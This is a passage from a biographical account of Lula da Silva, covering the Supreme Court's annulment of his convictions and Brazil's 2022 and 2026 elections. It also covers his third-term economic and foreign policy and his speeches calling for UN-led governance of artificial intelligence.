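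By that stage the Curitiba court could try only crimes committed directly against Petrobras. According to the official summary of the Supremo Tribunal Federal's *Ag.Reg. no Habeas Corpus 193.726 Paraná* (2021), the acts attributed to Lula did not relate to specific contracts between OAS and Petrobras. Moro had come close to conceding this in July 2017, when he wrote that he had never found that money from those contracts paid for the apartment. The STF concluded that the trial had violated Lula's right to his "natural judge", meaning that the court for a case is set in advance by general rules so nobody can choose a judge for a particular defendant.

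The full court upheld the decision on 15 April by 8 votes to 3, with Luiz Fux, Marco Aurélio and Nunes Marques dissenting. A week later it confirmed that the cases should go to Brasília, though two of the eight justices in the majority preferred São Paulo.

Dallagnol objected that higher courts, including the STF, had repeatedly approved the use of Curitiba, and that the prosecutors had followed the rules of the time (Congresso em Foco, 2021). His objection is partly fair, because the STF narrowed its position over several years and settled the question only after Lula had served 580 days. But the court had set the basic limit in 2015, before the prosecutors charged Lula, and Dallagnol himself had worried in 2016 about the link their claim depended on.

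### The biased judge

Lula's lawyers had filed a separate petition in 2018 arguing that Moro was biased. Fachin thought his own ruling on jurisdiction had made it unnecessary, but the other four members of his panel disagreed. The jurisdiction ruling cancelled the Curitiba court's decisions but let a judge in Brasília decide whether to reuse the evidence. A finding of bias would also cancel what Moro had authorised before the trial.

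On 23 March 2021 the panel ruled 3–2 that Moro had been biased in the apartment case. Cármen Lúcia decided the result by changing her December 2018 vote, as Crusoé reported in *Cármen Lúcia altera voto*. She joined Gilmar Mendes and Ricardo Lewandowski against Fachin and Nunes Marques.

The panel's official summary, reproduced in the Ministério Público Federal's *Habeas Corpus Nº 164.493/PR* (2021), an appeal by the federal prosecution service, relies on seven facts:

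- On 4 March 2016 Moro had police take Lula in for questioning without first summoning him.
- He tapped the phones of Lula, his family and his lawyers. For almost 30 days police recorded the calls of a law firm with 25 lawyers, which gave them advance knowledge of the defence's plans.
- On 16 March 2016, when Rousseff had just appointed Lula as her chief of staff, Moro released selected recordings, including some made after he had ordered the tapping to stop.
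- He intervened against Favreto's release order in 2018.
- In his sentence he accused the defence of trying to offend him, and cited a rule that stops a party from provoking a judge and then alleging bias.
- Six days before the first round of the 2018 election, he released plea-bargain testimony by Lula's former finance minister, Antônio Palocci, although no prosecutor had asked him to.
- He accepted a post in Bolsonaro's government.

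The panel decided that it did not need the leaked messages. It noted that they suggested Moro had worked with the prosecution, but also that they might be illegal evidence. In his closing statement in *Habeas Corpus 164.493 Paraná*, Mendes argued that the constitution requires more than a formal separation between accuser and judge. He said that a judge who takes on the task of fighting corruption ends up on the prosecution's side.

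Some of the seven facts are more persuasive than others. Moro's decision to become a minister is weak evidence of his motives two years earlier. The phone taps and the release of the recordings are much stronger evidence, because they happened before the trial and directly damaged the defence.

Fachin, dissenting in *HC 164493 / PR*, thought that disqualifying a judge required more than indications and narratives, though he did not defend unorthodox methods. Nunes Marques, who also dissented, pointed out that a habeas corpus case allows no new evidence and had given Moro no chance to answer the accusation. But the full court let the finding stand on 23 June by 7 votes to 4. The Rio Times reported that any new trial over the apartment would have to start from scratch, without the evidence from Curitiba.

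### Neither guilty nor innocent

The STF ruled that the wrong court had tried Lula and that the judge in the apartment case had been biased. It did not rule on his guilt or innocence, including whether he had accepted an apartment from OAS.

No other court has since decided whether Lula was guilty. Mendes extended the bias ruling to the Atibaia case and to one of the Lula Institute cases. Prosecutors appealed, arguing that the panel had limited its finding to the apartment case and that Hardt, not Moro, had sentenced Lula over Atibaia. In August 2021 a federal judge in Brasília rejected the Atibaia charges. The apartment case closed in January 2022 because the time limit for prosecution, which Brazilian law halves for defendants over 70, had run out. In a Supremo Tribunal Federal (2023) ruling on one of the Institute cases, Justice Dias Toffoli threw out evidence from Odebrecht's settlement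 with prosecutors and called Lula's imprisonment one of the worst judicial errors in Brazil's history. Toffoli had been a PT lawyer before Lula appointed him to the court, so he was hardly neutral.

Lula and his lawyers say he was persecuted. In a statement published by Brasil de Fato, the lawyers accused Moro and the prosecutors of colluding to imprison him unjustly and take away his political rights. The UN Human Rights Committee supported much of this in April 2022. It found violations of his rights to an impartial tribunal, privacy and the presumption of innocence, which made the 2018 ban on his candidacy arbitrary, according to UN News' *Lula trial in Brazil violated due process, says UN rights panel* (2022). The committee did not rule on whether he had taken bribes.

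Lula's opponents say that he escaped on procedural grounds. They can point out that the appeal judges upheld the apartment conviction unanimously, that the STF did not reject the evidence as false, and that the case ended because the time limit for prosecution expired. But the appeal judges were reviewing a record that Moro had shaped, and a fair trial requires an impartial judge. The evidence that Lula's trial was unfair is therefore strong, but there is weaker evidence that Moro and the prosecutors set out from the beginning to keep the PT from power, because they may simply have been convinced that he was guilty.

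The justices did not divide along party lines either. Fachin, a Rousseff appointee, voted against Lula on both habeas corpus and bias. Mendes, a Cardoso appointee who had blocked Lula from becoming chief of staff in 2016, led the majority on bias.

### Return to the presidency

For the 2022 election Lula chose a running mate from outside the left, as he had with José Alencar in 2002. He picked Geraldo Alckmin, his opponent in the 2006 runoff. Alckmin, who had said in 2017 that Lula wanted to return to the scene of the crime, left the PSDB after more than three decades and joined the Brazilian Socialist Party, a PT ally. Both men presented their alliance as a defence of democracy against Bolsonaro, who had claimed for years without evidence that Brazil's electronic voting machines were open to fraud.

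Lula won the runoff on 30 October 2022 with 50.90 per cent to Bolsonaro's 49.10. His lead was about 2.1 million votes out of more than 118 million, the narrowest since Brazil returned to direct presidential elections in 1989. He had won more than 60 per cent in 2002 and 2006. Alckmin probably reassured some centrist voters, and even a small effect could have decided such a close race. Moro, who had fallen out with Bolsonaro in 2020 but supported him in the runoff, won a seat in the Senate.

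Bolsonaro did not openly concede, and his supporters camped outside army bases to demand that the military step in. On 8 January 2023, a week after Lula's inauguration, thousands of them broke into Congress, the STF and the presidential palace in Brasília and wrecked offices and works of art. Lula, who was in São Paulo state, put the capital's security forces under federal control. Police cleared the buildings that evening and arrested well over a thousand people.

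Prosecutors alleged that, after losing the election, Bolsonaro and his aides had drafted a decree to overturn the result and sought the support of the armed forces, and that some officers had planned to kill Lula, Alckmin and Justice Alexandre de Moraes. On 11 September 2025 a five-member STF panel voted 4 to 1 to convict Bolsonaro and seven others of attempting a coup, and sentenced Bolsonaro to 27 years and three months. By the end of the year it had convicted 29 people over the plot.

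Bolsonaro's lawyers also complained that the judges were biased. Moraes, who led the case, was an alleged target of the plot. The panel also included Flávio Dino, Lula's former justice minister, and Cristiano Zanin, who had won both of Lula's 2021 cases as his lawyer before Lula appointed him to the court. The full STF refused to remove them. These connections gave Bolsonaro's supporters a reason to distrust the verdict, but important evidence came from Bolsonaro's own appointees. The former commanders of the army and air force testified that he had discussed ways to stay in power with them. Fux, the only dissenter, voted to annul the case because he believed the STF was the wrong court to try it, although he had rejected the same kind of objection from Lula in 2021.

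## The third term, statements on artificial intelligence and re-election, 2023–2026

Lula returned to office in January 2023 with fewer allies in Congress than in 2003. The PT held fewer than 70 of the 513 seats in the lower house, compared with 91 after the 2002 election. The economy grew by 3.2 per cent in 2023, 3.4 per cent in 2024 and 2.3 per cent in 2025. Unemployment averaged 5.6 per cent in 2025, the lowest since the current series began in 2012. In December 2023 Congress approved a tax reform that governments had been attempting for decades. It replaces five taxes on consumption with a value-added tax, which Brazil is phasing in between 2026 and 2033. Since January 2026 people earning up to 5,000 reais a month have paid no income tax, and a minimum tax on high incomes makes up for the lost revenue. Lula also backed a campaign to end the common six-day working week without cutting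 pay. The Brazilian Amazon lost 5,796 square kilometres of forest in the year to July 2025, half as much as in the year to July 2022.

His critics focused on spending. In 2023 the government replaced a strict cap on expenditure with a looser rule. Public debt rose by more than ten percentage points over the term, to over 82 per cent of GDP, according to MercoPress' *A judge appointed by Jair Bolsonaro rejects his son's case* (2026), which attributed the rise to mandatory spending. Interest costs also added to the debt, since the central bank kept its main rate at 15 per cent from June 2025 into early 2026. Environmentalists were angry when the licensing agency let Petrobras drill an exploratory well off the mouth of the Amazon in October 2025, weeks before Brazil hosted the UN climate talks in Belém. Lula answered that oil revenue would help pay for cleaner energy. In June 2025 Congress,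 which had a conservative majority, overturned his increase in a tax on financial transactions, though the STF restored most of it. In November Congress also overrode most of his vetoes of a law that loosened environmental licensing.

### The G20, BRICS and China

Brazil presided over the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, in 2024. Lula used the position to promote the anti-hunger policies of his first two terms to other countries. He told the G7 summit in June that many developing countries already had effective policies and that he aimed to find the money to expand them. At the Rio de Janeiro summit in November he launched a Global Alliance against Hunger and Poverty. The leaders also agreed to cooperate on taxing the very rich, another Brazilian proposal, but set no rate and took on no obligation.

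In July 2025 Lula hosted the BRICS summit, also in Rio. The group he had helped to found in 2009 now included Iran, Egypt, Ethiopia, the United Arab Emirates and Indonesia, which gave it more weight but made agreement harder. The Chinese president, Xi Jinping, stayed away, and Vladimir Putin, who faced an international arrest warrant, took part by video. At a virtual summit two months later, Lula said that the pillars of the order created in 1945 were giving way in an "accelerated and irresponsible" manner, according to *Discurso do presidente Lula na Cúpula Virtual do BRICS* (2025).

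China buys more than a quarter of Brazil's exports, over twice as much as the United States. Lula visited Beijing in 2023 and 2025 and welcomed Chinese investment. But he did not join the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure lending, when Xi Jinping came to Brasília in November 2024. His government also raised import duties on electric cars, most of which came from China.

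### Ukraine, Gaza and Venezuela

In February 2023, Brazil voted for the UN resolution demanding that Russia withdraw from Ukraine. Two months later, Lula said that the United States should stop encouraging the war and that Russia and Ukraine had both decided on it. A White House spokesman accused him of "parroting Russian and Chinese propaganda".

In 2024 Brazil and China jointly proposed a peace conference that both Russia and Ukraine would recognise. Lula told the G7 that Brazil had firmly condemned the invasion but that neither side could achieve all its aims by force. That military judgement was more defensible than his remarks about who was to blame for the war. Congresso em Foco reported that the plan would leave Russian troops in the areas they occupied, and that Ukraine and Washington criticised it. Their objection is understandable, because a ceasefire on those terms would have let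 Russia keep its gains during the talks.

Lula was much less cautious about Gaza. He called the Hamas attack of October 2023 terrorism, but in February 2024 he compared Israel's campaign with Hitler's killing of the Jews. Israel declared him unwelcome, and Brazil recalled its ambassador. At the G7 that June he dropped the comparison and made a legal argument instead, saying that the right of self-defence had turned into a right of revenge. He also endorsed South Africa's case against Israel at the International Court of Justice.

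Lula's position on Venezuela changed. In May 2023 he received Nicolás Maduro with honours and dismissed the charge of authoritarianism as a "narrative", and the presidents of Chile and Uruguay objected publicly. After Maduro claimed victory in the July 2024 election without publishing the detailed results, Brazil refused to recognise the result and then kept Venezuela out of BRICS. Lula still condemned the United States when its forces seized Maduro in January 2026. Rejecting the election result was compatible with opposing a foreign military operation to remove him.

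### The American tariffs

On 9 July 2025, two days after the BRICS summit ended, President Donald Trump announced a 50 per cent tariff on Brazilian goods. In a public letter to Lula, he called Jair Bolsonaro's trial a "witch hunt" that should end immediately. He also complained about Brazilian court orders against American social media companies and about unfair trade, although the United States sold Brazil more goods than it bought. The tariff took effect in August with exemptions for hundreds of products, including aircraft and orange juice. The United States also imposed financial sanctions on Alexandre de Moraes, the justice in charge of Bolsonaro's case.

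Lula offered to negotiate over trade but not over Bolsonaro's trial, and the STF convicted Bolsonaro in September. Trump then gradually backed down. He met Lula in Malaysia in October, removed the extra duty on coffee, beef and other foods in November, as American shoppers complained about prices, and lifted the sanctions on Moraes in December. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law Trump had used to impose the tariff did not authorise tariffs.

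In June 2026, The Brazilian Report's *At the G7, Lula brings his own agenda* still listed American tariffs among the pressures on Brazil, along with a European ban on its meat. At that summit Lula called protectionism and unilateralism "fallacious responses to the complexity of our problems", as quoted in MercoPress' *Lula criticizes the resurgence of protectionism and unilateralism at the G7 summit* (2026). In November he became the first Brazilian head of state to visit the Philippines, according to Agência Gov's *Lula nas Filipinas* (2026). Salbert's *Lula chega às Filipinas em busca de ampliar comércio* (2026) linked the trip to the search for markets to offset the tariffs.

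### The claim to be non-aligned

Lula presents all this as a refusal to choose between the United States and China. In *President Lula's Press Statement during the State Visit to India* (2026), he said that Brazil and India could strengthen the Global South and so prevent "a new Cold War between major powers". His defenders can point out that Brazil voted against the Russian invasion, has not joined the Belt and Road, and belongs to Mercosur, the South American customs union that reached a trade agreement with the European Union. They can also argue that Brazil has good reason not to take sides, because it sells so much to China and still needs American and European markets.

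Critics say Lula has been harder on the West than on its rivals. He attended Putin's Victory Day parade in Moscow in May 2025, in the fourth year of the war in Ukraine, and spoke far more sharply about Israel than about Russia. Brazil's record on trade and formal commitments does look non-aligned. The criticism is stronger for Lula's own statements, which have often lost him the trust of one of the sides he was offering to mediate between.

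### The argument about artificial intelligence

In his speeches on artificial intelligence (AI), Lula applies his older complaint about world trade to a new industry. At the G7 summit in Italy on 14 June 2024, he said that a few people and companies, based in even fewer countries, had gained unprecedented control of the digital economy, and that AI was making this worse. He wanted AI to be safe and transparent, to respect human rights and to have "the face of the Global South". To achieve this, he proposed intergovernmental rules "in which all States have a seat", in the translation by The Brazilian Report (2024).

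A year later he won support for this from BRICS. On 6 July 2025 he told the Rio summit that AI must not become a privilege for a few countries or "a tool of manipulation in the hands of millionaires". The leaders signed a declaration on AI the same day. According to D'Auria's *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*, they affirmed every country's right to set its own rules, protect its data and develop its own research. They also called on the United Nations to lead in making global rules.

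Lula developed the argument further on 19 February 2026 at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the fourth in a series of intergovernmental meetings that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. He first pointed to the unequal distribution of computing power, infrastructure and capital. He said a handful of conglomerates were also taking the data that citizens, companies and public bodies produced, without returning equivalent value to the countries it came from. LatestLY reported him as saying that when a few control the algorithms and the infrastructure, "it is not innovation but domination". He concluded that the UN should set the rules. According to the news agency ANBA, he acknowledged a Chinese plan for an international AI organisation and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which grew out of the G7, but said that neither could replace a body to which every country belongs.

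Lula's complaint about data resembles what he says about minerals. In 2024 he told the G7 that developing countries would stay dependent unless they added value to their natural resources. He treats data as another raw material that leaves the country cheaply and comes back as an expensive product. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because copying data does not use it up and Brazilians get services in return. His case is stronger when a government relies so heavily on a foreign supplier that it cannot easily switch or enforce its own laws.

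It is harder to show that the UN is the right remedy for domination. A forum of all states would avoid the kind of two-power deal that Amorim had objected to in farm trade. But the few countries where the leading AI companies are based could ignore its decisions, and its rules would have little effect without those countries. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, but neither can issue binding rules.

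In his summit speech in New Delhi, Lula also compared AI with nuclear technology, aviation, genetic engineering and the space race, innovations that he said could "multiply collective well-being or cast shadows upon it" (IANS, *Digital world returns to its homeland*, 2026). The harms he listed there included hate speech, disinformation, child pornography and the murder of women. In his 2024 G7 speech and his New Delhi press statement two days after the summit speech, he did not mention the possibility that people could lose the ability to direct or stop AI systems.

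Lula spoke about AI and the protection of children at the G7 in Évian, France, on 17 June 2026. He added autonomous weapons and worsening working conditions to his list of harms, and cited a UNICEF finding that one in five Brazilians aged 12 to 17 had suffered sexual exploitation or abuse online. He promoted a new Brazilian law that places duties on companies whose digital services are aimed at children. He was also more conciliatory towards the industry, calling the involvement of big technology companies "indispensable" to a safe digital future, according to Agência Gov's *No G7, Lula volta a defender regulação do ambiente digital* (2026).

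His address to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in the Philippines that November was sharper. It called the concentration of power in big technology companies a threat to national sovereignty and defended regulating their platforms, according to O Tempo's *Nas Filipinas, Lula diz que concentração das big techs ameaça soberania* (2026). The Rio Times' *Lula Text Says Big Tech Power Is a Threat* (2026) reported that the text also ruled out mining in Brazil that added no value there.

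### What Brazil has obtained

The results have been modest. Dias (2026), in *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit*, notes that the New Delhi declaration mentioned neither the UN nor multilateralism. It called instead for "multistakeholder engagement", in which companies share in governance with states. Lula signed it, reportedly with reluctance. India, the partner he had courted, also joined Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on supply chains for the AI industry, while Brazil had no part in the talks. Rafael Zanatta of Data Privacy Brasil, a digital rights group, told Dias that India's industrial policy closely matched what the United States wanted. Brazil did secure a digital partnership and an agreement on critical minerals, so the visit was more successful as bilateral diplomacy than as an attempt to change global rules.

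Lula's own policies also fit poorly with his speeches. After speaking in New Delhi, he met Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, and presented a plan to attract investment in data centres. Dias noted that Brazil's public sector had spent more than $200 million on Google products in three and a half years. The government estimated that tax breaks for data centres would cost 7.5 billion reais, and defended them by arguing that Brazil processed over 60 per cent of its data abroad. Tech Policy Press objected that the companies best placed to benefit were all foreign. The objection is strong, because moving servers to Brazil brings them within reach of Brazilian courts but does not make the country less dependent on the companies that run them.

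Brazil has not yet passed a general AI law. In December 2024 the Senate approved a bill that sorts AI systems by risk, prohibits some uses and requires developers to pay for copyrighted work used in training. On 19 November 2026 the bill was still waiting for a vote in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, and the government had made it a priority for the end of the year, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula prioriza regulação da IA e cotas no streaming* (2026). To pass it, Lula needs votes from a Congress he does not control.

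### The 2026 election

The TSE had barred Jair Bolsonaro from office until 2030, so his eldest son, Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, ran in his place. Flávio Bolsonaro led the first round on 4 October with about 47 per cent of the valid votes to Lula's 45, the first time Lula had trailed in a first round since 1998. Lula won the runoff on 25 October by 51.79 per cent to 48.21, with 99.99 per cent of votes counted. His margin was roughly twice that of 2022.

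In his victory speech, Lula said that Brazil had defeated foreign interference through digital platforms and needed stronger regulation of them. Xinhua's *Lula declares victory in Brazil's presidential runoff; Flavio Bolsonaro refuses to concede* (2026) reported the accusation without supporting evidence or a reply from the technology companies. Interference through a platform is a different charge from interference by the platform's owner and would require different evidence.

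Flávio Bolsonaro said it was "impossible" to recognise the result and called for the election to be annulled. He objected to an order by Justice Cristiano Zanin, Lula's former lawyer, that extended voting until 7 p.m. Zanin issued it at 5.01 p.m., when polling stations were due to close. Lula's coalition had asked for the extension because of a shortage of buses in cities such as Salvador and São Paulo. The order covered only stations that were still open. "I will never know how many votes I could have had," Bolsonaro said.

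The president of the TSE, Kassio Nunes Marques, answered at a press conference the next day that the extension had not changed the result. The Bolsonaros could not easily dismiss him, because Jair Bolsonaro had appointed him to the STF and he had voted against Lula in both of the 2021 cases. His statement was not, however, a ruling on a request for annulment.

Zanin's history with Lula made him a poor choice to issue the order, and its timing raised suspicion. But Bolsonaro's campaign had itself asked for longer voting hours in places hit by floods and power cuts, so it did not object to extensions in principle. To overturn the result, the campaign would need to show that the extra two hours could account for a lead of more than three and a half points. Trump sided with Bolsonaro, saying that Lula's camp had "applied the Biden playbook in Brazil". The conservative presidents of Chile and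 Paraguay, José Antonio Kast and Santiago Peña, congratulated Lula.
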